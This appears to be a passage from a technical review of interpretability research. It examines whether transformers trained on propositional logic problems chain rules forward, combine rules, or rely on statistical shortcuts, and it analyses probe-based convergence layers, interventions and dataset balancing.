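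Carmichael's main concern is that many probes only repeat what the model's output already shows. A model's next-token predictions are usually less certain when they are wrong, so a probe can predict errors just by detecting that uncertainty. In GPT-2, the correlation between the probe's score and the model's error fell from 0.514 to 0.289 after controlling for the probability of the model's top choice and the length of the hidden state. Across 14 models, these controls removed 60.3% of the correlation on average.

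A stricter test also controlled for the errors that a small neural network could predict from GPT-2's last layer. At layer 8 of 12, where the probe did best, this reduced the remaining correlation from 0.288 to 0.140. So the network recovered about half of the remaining signal from the last layer, but not the rest.

The provability score can still measure when the verdict settles despite this criticism, because the score is supposed to track the output and the aim is to find the layer from which it does. The criticism becomes serious if someone takes a high score as evidence that the model has carried out a proof, because the verdict of a model that guesses from statistical clues also settles at some layer. To test whether an early layer contains more than the eventual verdict, a researcher could compare problems with the same final score and check whether the early score still helps distinguish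 provable queries from unprovable ones.

Carmichael's results also suggest caution when comparing models. In one Pythia model, the correlation after the standard controls fell from 0.314 early in training to 0.106 at the end, even though the model kept getting better at predicting text. More flexible probes didn't restore the signal to the level found in most other Pythia models. Provability differs because a model that answers correctly must represent its verdict by the last layer. Even so, a score could settle earlier in one model than in another because the first model stores its verdict in a more readable form, not because it reasons faster.

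### How flexible a probe should be

A more flexible probe isn't necessarily better. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter et al., 2025), which Vompa and Tammet cite, shows that if researchers can use arbitrarily complicated functions to translate between a network's hidden states and an algorithm's variables, they can match any network perfectly to any algorithm, even when the network can't solve the task. They could then "find" both forward chaining and rule synthesis in the same model, and neither finding would be evidence that the model uses that method.

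A rotation is too restricted for that. It preserves the distance between any two hidden states, so if the states of provable and unprovable queries are mixed together at layer 2, they will be just as mixed after alignment. The alignment is also fitted to the last layer's hidden states, not to the steps of a particular algorithm, so it doesn't favour either account of the computation.

Because of this restriction, the probe misses anything a layer stores in a non-linear form. Suppose a layer represents provable queries as (1, 1) or (−1, −1) and unprovable ones as (1, −1) or (−1, 1). The two numbers together determine whether a query is provable, but no straight line separates the two groups, even after rotation. A later layer could convert this into a form that the output weights can read, and the score would then wrongly suggest that the model first determined provability at that later layer.

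Vompa and Tammet argue that a model has to store truth values in linear form because it must check them as premises in later steps. Zhang and colleagues' hand-built BERT does this by keeping each truth value in its own position in the hidden state. For trained models, however, the claim is an assumption, and it is less convincing for models with a feed-forward part, which can combine several numbers non-linearly before using the result. The argument also applies less to the query than to intermediate conclusions, because a model may never need the query as a premise.

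### Changing the hidden states

Researchers can test whether a model uses a verdict by changing the verdict at one layer, along a direction given by the probe, and running the remaining layers as usual. In the two-dimensional example, the difference between the output weights for "provable" and "unprovable" is (1, 2), which becomes (2, −1) at the early layer after undoing the rotation. Reflecting the hidden state (3, −3) along that direction gives (−4.2, 0.6), which has the same length but lowers the provability score from 0.95 to 0.05. In a real model with 256 dimensions, the reflection would change only the hidden state's component along that one direction.

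If the final answer then switches to "unprovable", and changes of the same size in random directions don't have this effect, the later layers must depend on what the probe found. If the answer stays the same, the model may not use the verdict at that layer, or it may recover the verdict from a copy in another token.

Swapping hidden states between problems, as Yao and colleagues did with multi-hop questions, would give a second estimate of the settling layer without using the rotation or the output weights. It requires two nearly identical problems, one provable and one unprovable, which Vompa and Tammet's data augmentation already produces. At each layer in turn, a researcher would take the hidden state from which the model answers the provable problem and insert it into the unprovable one. The answer should stay "unprovable" while the inserted state doesn't yet contain the verdict, because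 the later layers should retrieve the correct verdict from the rest of the problem. Once the state contains the verdict, the answer should change to "provable". If the change came at about the layer where the provability score settles, it would be hard to dismiss the score as a product of the alignment.

Interventions could also help distinguish forward chaining from rule synthesis. Suppose researchers remove, at the right layer, the information that B is proved in the chain from A to E. A model that chains forwards should then fail to prove E, but a model that has already combined rules to bypass B should be unaffected. If a model has learned a mixture of the two methods, the intervention could block the proof on some problems but not others. Researchers would need to report results separately for different numbers of premises and different depths, because an average over all problems could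 hide the mixture.

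## The layer where the answer settles, compared with proof depth

Each problem has one proof depth but a provability score at every layer, so to compare them a researcher has to reduce the scores to a single convergence layer, the layer at which the answer settles. The researcher has to decide how high the score must be, whether it must stay there, and what share of the problems must meet the condition. For proofs of depth 1 to 6, forward chaining and rule synthesis predict convergence layers only one to three apart, so these decisions can determine which of the two the data seem to support.

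### Defining the convergence layer

For a single query, let pₗ be the probability that the probe gives to the correct label after layer ℓ, and let τ be a threshold. The query's convergence layer is the smallest ℓ such that

pₘ ≥ τ for every layer m from ℓ to the last

If the probability at the last layer is below τ, the query never converges. The convergence layer for a set of problems is the first layer by which at least a share q of the queries has converged.

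Suppose an 8-layer model gives a provable query these scores (the numbers are invented):

| Layer | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Provability score | 0.52 | 0.71 | 0.93 | 0.64 | 0.88 | 0.96 | 0.98 | 0.99 |

With a threshold of 0.5, the query converges at layer 1. With 0.75 it converges at layer 5, because the score dips at layer 4, and with 0.9 it converges at layer 6. If the score only had to reach the threshold once, both 0.75 and 0.9 would give layer 3. For a proof of depth 6, doubling predicts layer 3 and one step per layer predicts layer 6, so the same curve could support either prediction.

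The score can also cross a threshold without any sudden change in the computation. A score of 0.9 corresponds to a difference of 2.2 between the two logits, and 0.99 to a difference of 4.6. If the difference grew by exactly 1 per layer, the score would pass 0.9 at layer 3 and 0.99 at layer 5, although nothing special would happen at either layer. Vompa and Tammet plot the logits alongside the probabilities, making it easier to distinguish a sudden change from steady growth.

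The convergence layer depends just as much on the share of queries required to converge. Suppose that out of 100 queries, 20 have converged by layer 1, 55 by layer 2, 80 by layer 3, 87 by layer 4, 91 by layer 5, 95 by layer 6, 98 by layer 7 and all of them by layer 8. The convergence layer is then 2 if the required share is half, 3 if it is three quarters and 6 if it is 95%.

A quartile curve can settle at an earlier layer than the individual queries behind it. If the lower quartile is above τ at some layer, at least 75% of the queries are above τ there, but they may not be the same queries at every layer. Suppose 20% of the queries dip below τ at layer 4 and a different 20% dip below it at layer 5. The lower quartile stays above τ at both layers, but only 60% of the queries do.

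One could measure convergence towards the model's final answer instead of the correct label. The two measures agree on every query the model gets right. When the model is wrong, only the measure based on its final answer can identify a layer where the score settles, because the score never settles on the correct label.

### What the accounts predict

Vompa and Tammet compare the layer number with ⌈log₂ δ⌉ for rule synthesis and with δ for forward chaining. Depending on how a model applies the facts, reads the problem and produces the answer, the predictions can be higher:

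| Proof depth δ | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doubling, ⌈log₂ δ⌉ | 0 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| Doubling, with one more layer to apply the fact | 1 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| One step per layer | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
| One step per layer, with parsing and readout | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |

The last row is Zhang and colleagues' hand-built BERT, which spends one layer on parsing and one on the answer.

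The meaning of the zero at depth 1 depends on how the layers are numbered. If layer 0 is the input, the query token's vector there contains only its own name and role, and no information about the facts or rules. With equally many provable and unprovable queries, the score then can't be right for much more than half of them. If layer 0 is the output of the first layer, the zero makes sense, but every prediction in the first and third rows takes one more layer than the number given.

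It is therefore safer to compare how much the convergence layer rises as proofs get deeper. From depth 1 to depth 6, it should rise by five layers if the model completes one proof step per layer, and by three if the number of steps covered doubles with each layer. A provable query of depth 0 is one of the given facts, so its convergence layer measures how many layers the model needs to find the query among the facts and record the answer. Subtracting this baseline from the convergence layers at other depths would remove most of the uncertainty about parsing and readout, provided that these take the same number of layers at every depth.

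### The one-premise and three-premise curves

The central experiment uses one of Vompa and Tammet's 8-layer models, trained on RP problems with the bidirectional mask, the corrective objective and the augmented data. They evaluated it on two sets of problems, one in which every rule has a single premise and one in which every rule has three. For each proof depth from 0 to 6, they used the Procrustes-aligned probe to compute the probability of the correct label from the query token's hidden state at every layer. A bold line shows the median at each layer, and a shaded band shows the interquartile range.

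With one-premise rules, the lower quartile starts to converge at about layer ⌈log₂ δ⌉, where δ is the proof depth. For depth 6 that is layer 3, whereas forward chaining at one round per layer would need six layers. Vompa and Tammet take this as support for rule synthesis. With three-premise rules, the lower quartile does not start to converge until the layer number reaches the proof depth, which they take as support for forward chaining.

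They give no numerical threshold for convergence. They cite the lower quartile for the one-premise result but no statistic for the three-premise one, so they may not have described the two results by the same standard.

Both curves come from the same trained weights, so differences between training runs can't explain why one set of problems settles earlier than the other. But a single model can't show whether another training run would produce the same contrast, and nobody seems to have repeated the experiment independently. The nearest independent result, Yao and colleagues' finding of one extra layer per hop, concerns recall and is based on accuracy rather than a probe.

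The layer where the answer settles could also depend on which token is read. In the corrective training format, a token marking direct mode stands between the problem and the direct answer. If the model answers from that token, it first has to retrieve the verdict from the problem's tokens. The answer could then settle later than the score at the query token, and the delay could differ between the two kinds of rules.

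### Does early settling show rule synthesis?

In the one-premise curve, the probe finds the right verdict before forward chaining could have derived it at one round per layer. This is good evidence against strict one-step-per-layer forward chaining, as long as the model is deriving its answers at all. But it supports doubling only if no other method would settle on the answer equally early, and at least one other method would.

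Suppose the model works from both ends of the chain. In each layer, it marks one more predicate that follows from the facts and one more predicate from which the query follows. When the two sets of marks meet, the query is provable. This takes about ⌈δ/2⌉ layers:

| Proof depth δ | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doubling, ⌈log₂ δ⌉ | 0 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 4 |
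| From both ends, ⌈δ/2⌉ | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 4 | 4 | 6 |

From depth 2 to depth 6, the doubling formula (logarithmic growth) and linear growth at half a layer per step give identical predictions. They differ at depth 1, but there the doubling formula gives a layer at which the query token may not have received any information. The published range of depths is therefore too narrow to distinguish the two kinds of growth.

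Search from both ends would also explain why three-premise rules take more layers. With one-premise rules, the model only has to mark each predicate that leads to the query, but with three-premise rules, the backward half also has to record which predicates are needed together. If it can't, only the forward half is left, and convergence should take about δ layers. One could call the backward half a limited kind of rule synthesis, since it derives the query from earlier and earlier predicates. But it extends only the rules for the query, and it does so one step at a time rather than by doubling.

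Statistical clues could also explain early settling. Vompa and Tammet's 2-layer models are accurate enough on one-premise problems to put the lower quartile on the correct side of one half after two layers, even at depth 6, where doubling predicts layer 3. An 8-layer model may not use its first two layers in the same way, but the 2-layer models' accuracy shows that the answer can settle early on these problems without a completed proof.

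When Vompa and Tammet's weight-tied model settled on RP problems after fewer passes than the proof depth, they instead took early settling as a sign of shortcuts. Models that answer directly may commonly rely on shortcuts. Lin (2025), in *Implicit Reasoning in Transformers is Reasoning through Shortcuts*, found that models trained on problems without a fixed pattern tend to overfit one pattern and fail to generalise further. We therefore can't infer rule synthesis from an early convergence layer without independent evidence that the model is combining rules.

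Deeper problems would help to distinguish doubling from search at both ends, but this 8-layer model is a poor choice for them. A model of this kind gets 72.9% right on RP problems of depth 7 to 12 with at most 30 predicates. Since more than a quarter of its answers are wrong, the lower quartile over the whole group can never settle on the correct side. Vompa and Tammet's 64-layer model gets 97.4% of the same problems right, so its curves could show whether convergence grows like log₂ δ or like δ/2. Only the shape of the growth could be compared, since a model with that many layers may use several of them for one step.

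### Does late settling show forward chaining?

The three-premise curve is harder to interpret because a score can settle late even if the model works out the answer early. The alignment is exact at the last layer, so a poor fit at earlier layers can make the computation look slow.

The fit may be worse for the three-premise problems because the rotation comes from training problems whose rules have a mixture of one, two and three premises. If each number is equally likely, a random problem with just ten rules has three premises in every rule about once in 59,000 times. The three-premise test set is therefore unlike the problems used to train the model and fit the rotation. The one-premise set is just as unusual, but its rules need only one lookup each.

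The number of premises also affects how difficult the problems are. A one-premise proof of depth 6 takes six rule applications. In a problem with 30 predicates, a three-premise proof of the same depth can involve deriving up to 27 of them, since at least three have to be facts before any rule can apply. The model has to find three premises for every rule and keep track of more intermediate conclusions. This could delay the verdict even if the model used the same method on both sets.

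To separate some of these effects, researchers could take one-premise chains and add two given facts, S and T, as premises to every rule, so that A → B becomes A ∧ S ∧ T → B. Each rule would then have three premises, but a proof of depth 6 would still need only six rule applications. If convergence remained early, the number of premises alone couldn't explain the delay on ordinary three-premise problems. If it came as late as on those problems, proof size would be an unlikely cause.

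### Wrong answers that look like late ones

Because the published curves show the probability of the correct label, a wrong answer lowers them at every layer where it scores higher than the correct one. This affects the three-premise curve most. At depth 6, Vompa and Tammet's 8-layer models get 95% of one-premise problems right but 81% of three-premise problems. Since 19% of the final answers are wrong, the lower quartile is close to the failures even at the last layer.

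The lower quartile settles when 75% of all queries are on the correct side. With one-premise rules, that is 79% of the queries the model eventually answers correctly (75 out of 95), and with three-premise rules it is 93% (75 out of 81). The lower quartile can therefore settle while the slowest fifth or so of these queries are still on the wrong side with one-premise rules, but only the slowest 7% or so with three-premise rules.

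This can produce the whole published contrast at depth 6 without any difference in speed. Suppose the invented distribution from the definition of the convergence layer describes the correctly answered queries in both sets, and the model's wrong answers are wrong at every layer.

| Layer | Correctly answered queries that have settled | All one-premise queries settled correctly | All three-premise queries settled correctly |
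|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 19% | 16% |
| 2 | 55% | 52% | 45% |
| 3 | 80% | 76% | 65% |
| 4 | 87% | 83% | 70% |
| 5 | 91% | 86% | 74% |
| 6 | 95% | 90% | 77% |
| 7 | 98% | 93% | 79% |
| 8 | 100% | 95% | 81% |

The share of correctly settled queries passes 75% at layer 3 with one-premise rules and at layer 6 with three-premise rules. These are the layers that doubling and forward chaining predict, although the model solves both kinds of problem equally fast.

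Wrong answers are a weaker explanation at smaller depths. At depth 5, the accuracies are 98% and 90%, and the same distribution would give layers 3 and 4, while forward chaining predicts layer 5 for the three-premise problems. If the published curves follow proof depth closely at depths 3, 4 and 5, wrong answers alone probably don't explain them. Depth 6 is the most informative because the two accounts differ most there, but wrong answers also distort the results most at that depth.

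Restricting the curves to correctly answered queries would remove this distortion, but it would also remove many of the hardest three-premise problems and could make the rest look too fast. Measuring convergence towards the model's own final answer would keep every query. If three-premise problems still settled around layer δ under both measures, the evidence for a real difference in speed would be much stronger. The median is also less sensitive to failures than the lower quartile, since it is reached once only 62% of the eventual successes have settled with three premises and 53% with one.

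### When the model mixes methods

A model may use different methods on different problems. Attention may be able to join two one-premise rules, because the result still has only one premise, but not rules with several premises. The same model would then combine one-premise rules and chain forwards through the others. Vompa and Tammet's two captions could then each be right for some problems but not for all of them.

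The mixture could also exist within one set of problems. Suppose that at proof depth 6, 60% of the queries settle at layer 3 and 40% at layer 6. The median would then converge at layer 3, which looks like doubling, and the lower quartile at layer 6, which looks like forward chaining. Between those layers, the interquartile range would be wide. A histogram of the individual convergence layers would show two groups, whereas a method that takes the same number of layers on every problem of a given depth should produce only one.

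Vompa and Tammet suggest such a mixture, but after probing hundreds of checkpoints they conclude that the exact mechanisms "remain elusive". In their captions, they describe the curves only as supporting rule synthesis and forward chaining.

### Unprovable queries

An early answer to an unprovable query may be the model's default. Zhang and colleagues' hand-built BERT treats every query as unproved until a rule or fact proves it. If we read its answer at every layer, an unprovable query has the correct label from the start, while a provable query of depth 6 has the wrong label until layer 8. Averaging the two convergence layers would give 4.5, which describes neither query.

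The confident "unprovable" reading in the early layers is provisional, because it changes if the model later finds a proof. Suppose this BERT were tested on equal numbers of provable and unprovable queries at every depth from 0 to 6. After layer 4, it would have found the proofs of depth 0, 1 and 2, and only 64% of the queries that still read "unprovable" would end that way. The share would be 88% after layer 7 and 100% after layer 8. An unprovable query gives the same reading throughout, so its curve can't show when the model has ruled out a proof.

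This matters for the published curves because Vompa and Tammet aggregate scores across the evaluation set and describe no separate curves for provable and unprovable queries. Their evaluation sets contain 500 queries of each kind at every depth. If the model starts by defaulting to "unprovable", the 500 unprovable queries are correct from the beginning, and the lower quartile reaches the correct side once 250 of the provable ones have switched. A lower quartile on the correct side would then mean only that half of the provable queries had settled, even though three quarters of all queries were correct.

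The same default would make the errors at depth 6 more serious for provable queries. If all the wrong answers on three-premise problems were missed proofs, an overall error rate of 19% would mean that the model missed 38% of the proofs. The lower quartile would then be reached only once the model had found about four fifths of the proofs that it does find. If the errors fell mostly on unprovable queries, the same curve would have a different explanation, so the combined accuracy isn't enough to interpret the curve.

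Plotting separate curves for provable and unprovable queries would show whether the model has a default answer. If the default were "unprovable", the provability score would start low for both kinds of query and later rise for the provable ones. With no default, both scores would start near one half, then rise for provable queries and fall for unprovable ones. The provable curve would be better to compare with proof depth, because δ for an unprovable query depends on the assumption of forward chaining.

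Closely matched problems can also help find the layer where the model reaches its verdict on an unprovable query. Vompa and Tammet's augmentation makes an unprovable problem provable by adding a rule that completes a proof, and it tries to remove another rule with the same conclusion. The two versions are nearly identical, so any default answer should affect their scores about equally. The first layer where the scores clearly separate is therefore the first where the probe can detect that the model distinguishes the two. For the hand-built BERT and a proof of depth 6, this would be layer 8, even though the unprovable version had the correct label from layer 1.

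## Early answers that rest on statistical shortcuts

If a model settles on "provable" at layer 3 for a proof of depth 6, it may have found the proof by a method faster than one step per layer, such as rule synthesis. Or it may have guessed from a feature that is correlated with provability, such as a long list of rules. Counting rules takes no more layers for a deep proof than for a shallow one, so the model can guess very early. If the guess is usually right, the confidence curve looks much the same as it would if the model had found the proof.

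*Transformers Provably Learn Algorithmic Solutions for Graph Connectivity* shows that the same layers can contain both an algorithm and a statistical shortcut. The task is to label every pair of nodes in an undirected graph as connected or not. The paper proves that L layers of a simplified transformer can do this for any graph whose connected nodes are at most 3ᴸ steps apart. Those layers can also run a heuristic that ignores paths and predicts "connected" when both nodes have many edges.

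Ordinary two-layer transformers trained on random 20-node graphs labelled almost every new random graph perfectly, but almost no graphs made of two separate ten-node chains. Two layers are enough for these chains, whose paths are at most nine steps long. According to the paper, the models failed because of their training data. They can correctly label connected nodes more than nine steps apart only by using a statistical shortcut, so training on graphs with such pairs strengthens the shortcut. A model trained only on graphs without such pairs did well on the chains.

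### BERT on two kinds of logic problem

Zhang and colleagues found a similar failure in logic problems. They trained BERT, in the same architecture as their hand-built version, on RP problems, on LP problems and on a mixture of the two. These are the percentages of correct answers, with the training problems named first in each heading:

| Proof depth | RP, tested on RP | RP, tested on LP | LP, tested on LP | LP, tested on RP | Mixture, tested on mixture | Mixture, tested on LP\* |
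|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 99.9 | 99.8 | 100.0 | 97.3 | 99.9 | 98.1 |
| 1 | 99.8 | 99.8 | 100.0 | 66.9 | 99.9 | 97.2 |
| 2 | 99.7 | 99.3 | 99.9 | 53.0 | 99.8 | 92.5 |
| 3 | 99.3 | 96.0 | 99.9 | 54.2 | 99.4 | 80.3 |
| 4 | 98.3 | 90.4 | 99.7 | 59.5 | 98.8 | 65.8 |
| 5 | 97.5 | 75.0 | 99.7 | 65.6 | 98.1 | 55.6 |
| 6 | 95.5 | 57.3 | 99.0 | 69.2 | 95.6 | 55.2 |

Training on both kinds didn't solve the problem, because the model still did little better than guessing on the deepest LP\* problems.

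Both generators can produce any problem in SimpleLogic, so Zhang and colleagues conclude from these failures that BERT had not learned to reason. BERT may still have learned part of the logic, since the model trained on RP scored above 99% on LP problems up to depth 2.

The model trained on LP did worst on RP at depth 2 and improved as proofs got deeper. A method that builds proofs has no reason to do better at depth 6 than at depth 2, so this model was probably using a clue that is more reliable on deep problems. Enström, Kjellberg and Johansson (2024) repeated the experiment in *Reasoning in Transformers* and found the same pattern, although their model scored 92.5% at depth 1, compared with 66.9% for the original.

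### Why the number of rules is a clue

Adding a rule to a problem can make more predicates provable but never makes a provable one unprovable. So with the predicates and facts fixed, a query is more likely to be provable when there are more rules. Zhang and colleagues argue that this holds for any dataset not deliberately constructed to prevent it. In their RP problems, about half of the queries are provable with 38 rules and 92.7% with 80.

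Other features, such as rule length, also help predict provability in RP. A rule with three premises is harder to satisfy than a rule with one, so queries tend to be unprovable when the rules are longer.

To test whether BERT used the number of rules, Zhang and colleagues built a balanced version of RP in which half of the queries were provable at each rule count up to 80. At depth 6, the model trained on ordinary RP scored 95.5% on ordinary problems and 88.3% on balanced ones. Some of this drop may be due to the balanced problems being harder, because a model trained on them also scored lower on balanced problems (94.4%) than on ordinary ones (97.0%). But training on the balanced set also raised accuracy on LP at depth 6 from 57.3% to 68.1%, which is better evidence that the rule-count clue had hurt performance.

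Removing several clues at once requires a much larger starting set of problems. If a share p > 1/2 of the problems with some feature are provable, balancing provable and unprovable problems leaves only a fraction 2(1 − p) of them. Among RP problems with 15 facts, 90.8% are provable, so the starting set must be about 5.5 times as large as the balanced one. Fixing the average rule length and the number of rules as well raises the provable share to 99.1% and the factor to 55.6.

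Enström and colleagues later trained BART, a text-generating model, to write a whole proof before its verdict. It still used shortcuts. When trained on RP, it scored 84.5% on RP and 75.2% on LP. They then trained BART to choose only the next rule, while a symbolic program applied the rule and updated the facts. This system scored above 99.8% on every combination of training and test set. Knowing the number of rules barely helps in choosing the next one, so the model gains little from that shortcut. But the system runs the model separately for each step, so it doesn't solve the problem for models that predict the answer directly.

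*RobustLR* (2022) instead changed the LP generator, using negation to control the mix of true and false labels within each problem. Horn clauses have no negation, so that method can't be used here.

### A shortcut created by balancing

Balancing a dataset can itself create a statistical shortcut. Vompa and Tammet found that when they balanced unprovable RP problems by the depth of a backward search, most of these problems still had shallow forward depth. The provable problems had no such skew, so a problem in which forward chaining ran for many rounds was probably provable.

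Suppose forward chaining reaches round 6 in one in seven provable problems and one in seventy unprovable ones. If there are equally many of both, a problem that reaches round 6 is provable ten times out of eleven, whatever the query is.

Vompa and Tammet therefore balanced unprovable problems by forward depth instead. This removes most of the clue, but probably not all of it. Forward chaining adds nothing new after round δ if the query is unprovable, but it may continue if the query is provable. In the chain from A to E, for example, the query B has depth 1, but the rules add new predicates until round 4. At equal δ, forward chaining therefore still tends to run longer in provable problems.

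### The r2 heuristic

Vompa and Tammet's r2 heuristic targets simpler clues. For each training problem, it makes a second version that is almost identical but has the opposite label. To make a provable RP problem unprovable, it works as follows:

1. It removes a rule or fact, choosing the one whose removal leaves the greatest forward depth.
2. It usually adds a replacement. For a rule, this is another rule with the same conclusion but different premises, which don't restore the proof. For a fact, it is another fact that keeps the depth as great as possible.
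3. It repeats these steps, up to 100 times, until the query is unprovable.

To make an unprovable problem provable, the procedure adds one rule that completes a proof of the intended depth and removes another rule that concludes the query. If it can't find a suitable change, it keeps the original problem.

If the chain from A to E has an extra rule, G → C, and nothing proves G, then replacing D → E with G → E makes E unprovable. Both versions have five rules and one fact, and E appears equally often in each, so a model can't determine the label from these counts.

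The table gives the correlation between several features and the label, on a scale from −1 to 1. The last column combines the original RP problems with their r2 versions.

| Feature | LP, original | RP, original | RP, r2 versions | RP, combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of rules | 0.416 | 0.277 | −0.247 | 0.019 |
| Occurrences of the query | −0.068 | 0.431 | −0.298 | 0.078 |
| Rules that conclude the query | 0.090 | 0.486 | −0.270 | 0.131 |
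| Number of facts | −0.171 | 0.123 | −0.070 | 0.030 |
| Rules per fact | 0.437 | −0.139 | −0.024 | −0.100 |

Some features predict opposite answers in RP and LP, so a model that learns them from one will make mistakes on the other. The number of facts also shows a limit to Zhang and colleagues' argument. Adding facts, like adding rules, can never make a provable predicate unprovable, yet in these LP problems, queries are less likely to be provable when there are more facts.

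The combined correlations are small mainly because the correlations in the two halves cancel out. Vompa and Tammet point out that a transformer might learn to recognise which problems r2 has altered and apply a different shortcut to each half.

They also give a mathematical reason why r2 should discourage simple shortcuts. Suppose a linear classifier multiplies a vector of counts, φ, by a vector of weights, w. To separate the two versions of a problem by a margin ε, it needs |w · Δφ| ≥ ε, where Δφ is the difference between their counts. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, this requires

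‖w‖ ≥ ε / ‖Δφ‖

If the difference between the counts shrinks to a tenth, the minimum size of the weights needed to separate the pair grows tenfold. Training penalises large weights, so the classifier must either fail to separate the pair or incur the penalty. If the counts are identical, no weights can separate them. The argument covers only linear classifiers on simple counts, so it doesn't rule out more complicated shortcuts a transformer could learn.

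### What r2 changed

The corrective objective teaches direct answers and written derivations together. In 8-layer models trained with it, r2 raised direct accuracy on LP by 7.1 percentage points (± 3.0) within the training depths and by 9.2 points (± 2.3) at depths 7 to 12.

Because r2 doubles the number of training problems, Vompa and Tammet also tested it on half of the original data. Accuracy on LP still rose from 76.9% to 85.1%, compared with 85.2% on the full data. The extra data therefore doesn't explain the gain, although the size of the gain varied considerably across the three training runs.

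Without the corrective objective, r2 brought no average gain on LP within the training depths. At depths 7 to 12 it added 2.2 points (± 2.0), which still left accuracy close to guessing. On RP, it often ruined performance:

| Model without the corrective objective | RP accuracy without r2 | RP accuracy with r2 |
|---|---|---|
| Causal mask | 87.9 | 55.7 |
| Causal mask, feed-forward part | 87.6 | 53.9 |
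| Bidirectional mask | 89.2 | 83.3 |
| Bidirectional mask, feed-forward part | 91.8 | 53.6 |

Vompa and Tammet suggest that a model that relies only on spurious clues has nothing left to learn from once r2 removes them. If so, an accuracy of almost 90% on RP is weak evidence of reasoning. The bidirectional model without a feed-forward part still reached 83.3%, so it either learned some of the logic or found clues that r2 did not remove.

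### One layer applied eight times

Vompa and Tammet's Universal Transformer applies a single trained layer eight times, so each iteration could in principle be one round of forward chaining. They trained it on RP with r2, the bidirectional mask and the corrective objective. These are its direct accuracies within the training limits, compared with those of ordinary 8-layer models:

| Model | RP | LP\* | LP |
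|---|---|---|---|
| Universal, with feed-forward part | 99.9 | 99.4 | 95.9 |
| Ordinary, with feed-forward part | 99.2 | 97.8 | 89.1 |
| Universal, without feed-forward part | 98.1 | 96.6 | 85.9 |
| Ordinary, without feed-forward part | 98.4 | 96.7 | 85.2 |

They then traced the answers of the universal model with a feed-forward part on problems of depth 6. The answer settled before iteration 6 on RP, but only at about iteration 6 or later on LP. They give the LP timing as iteration 6 or later in the text, but as after iteration 6 in the caption. They interpret the early answers on RP as a sign of shortcuts and the later ones on LP as support for forward chaining.

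The comparison is evidence against rule synthesis. The weights and proof depth are the same in both cases, and LP rules should, if anything, be easier to combine, so a model that relied on rule synthesis should settle on its answer at least as early for LP as for RP.

Vompa and Tammet don't identify the shortcut, and r2 had already weakened the obvious candidates. Guessing alone is also unlikely to be right 99.9% of the time. The model may guess first and work out the proof in later iterations. If the guess is right for 80% of queries, the median and lower quartile are on the correct side from the start, even if the model later corrects the other 20%.

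The late answers on LP have other possible explanations. The model gets 4.1% of LP problems wrong across the seven depths. If all the errors were at depth 6, about 29% of the answers there would be wrong, enough to stop the lower quartile from settling on the correct side. The median would be less affected. The score could also settle later if the probe's rotation fits LP less well.

### Separating a shortcut from rule synthesis

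A better test would use pairs of problems that differ only in whether the facts lead to the query. Take two chains of six rules:

- A → B → C → D → E → F → G
- P → Q → R → S → T → U → V

The only fact is A and the query is G, which is provable at depth 6. Swapping the conclusions of C → D and R → S gives C → S and R → D. Forward chaining from A then leads to V instead of G, so the query is unprovable.

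Every predicate appears as often as before, both as a premise and as a conclusion. Forward chaining still runs for six rounds and derives six new predicates. A model can therefore distinguish the two versions only by determining whether A leads to G.

If the model combines rules, its scores for the two versions should separate after about three or four layers. If it performs one round of forward chaining per layer, they should separate at about layer 6. If it relies on a shortcut first and derives the proof later, both versions should get the same early score, and one should change later. This test can expose a shortcut, but it can't establish that the model combines rules, because a search from both ends would also separate the scores early.

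Varying the proof depth would provide another check. A guess based on counts should settle at about the same layer for every depth, whereas rule synthesis should take longer for deeper proofs. Vompa and Tammet's published traces for the Universal Transformer cover only depth 6.

Changing hidden states could show whether the answer depends on an intermediate result. Lin did this with arithmetic problems such as a = 4 + 6, d = a + 5, c = 1 + d, where the model must find c. Lin replaced some of the model's hidden states with states from a problem with different numbers. In one version d was still 15, and in the other it was 9. Replacing states after the second step had little effect on the answer when d stayed the same and a larger effect when d changed, which suggests that the later steps used the value of d.

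The equivalent for logic would be to change how D is proved, first leaving it provable and then making it unprovable. If neither change affects the answer, the model may have combined rules to bypass D, or it may be guessing. The paired chains could help decide between these explanations.

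## Whether intermediate conclusions appear in proof order

Several methods can make the query's score settle at the same layer, but they differ in whether and when they prove the intermediate conclusions. In the chain from A to E, forward chaining has to prove B before C, C before D and D before E. If the transformer uses forward chaining, a probe should be able to read each predicate as "provable" at an earlier layer than any predicate that depends on it. Rule synthesis, by contrast, can prove E without proving B, C or D.

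The table gives the layer at which each predicate would first be proved, not counting layers for reading the problem or giving the answer:

| Method | B | C | D | E |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forward chaining | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| Rule synthesis, applying facts in every layer | 1 | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| Rule synthesis, applying the fact only to the query's rule | never | never | never | 3 |
| Backward search from the query | never | never | never | about 4 |

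In the second row, a model that both combines rules and applies facts to them in every layer never proves a predicate before the ones it depends on, but it can prove several in the same layer. C and D become provable together, and if the chain went on to H, then E, F, G and H would all become provable in the next layer. Establishing forward chaining therefore requires finding the intermediate conclusions in the model and showing that each appears at least one layer after the one before it.

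### Probing every token of the problem

Vompa and Tammet applied their Procrustes-aligned probe to every token of the problem, not just the query. The probe labels each token "provable" or "unprovable", and they compared these labels with a logic solver's results. They measured agreement using the F1 score, the harmonic mean of precision (the share of "provable" labels that are correct) and recall (the share of provable cases that the probe labels "provable"). On LP problems of depth up to 6, the F1 score was higher in models with more layers.

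The experiment is based on the idea that a forward-chaining model could save memory by spreading its list of proved predicates across the problem. The result favours forward chaining over the methods in the third and fourth rows of the table, which never prove B, C or D. It isn't evidence against the method in the second row, in which the model combines rules but still proves every intermediate conclusion.

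The corrective objective may also have led the models to mark intermediate conclusions, since information about which predicates are provable would help a model write a derivation even if its direct answer didn't use it. Models trained only on direct answers would be the obvious control, but the deep ones failed to learn the task.

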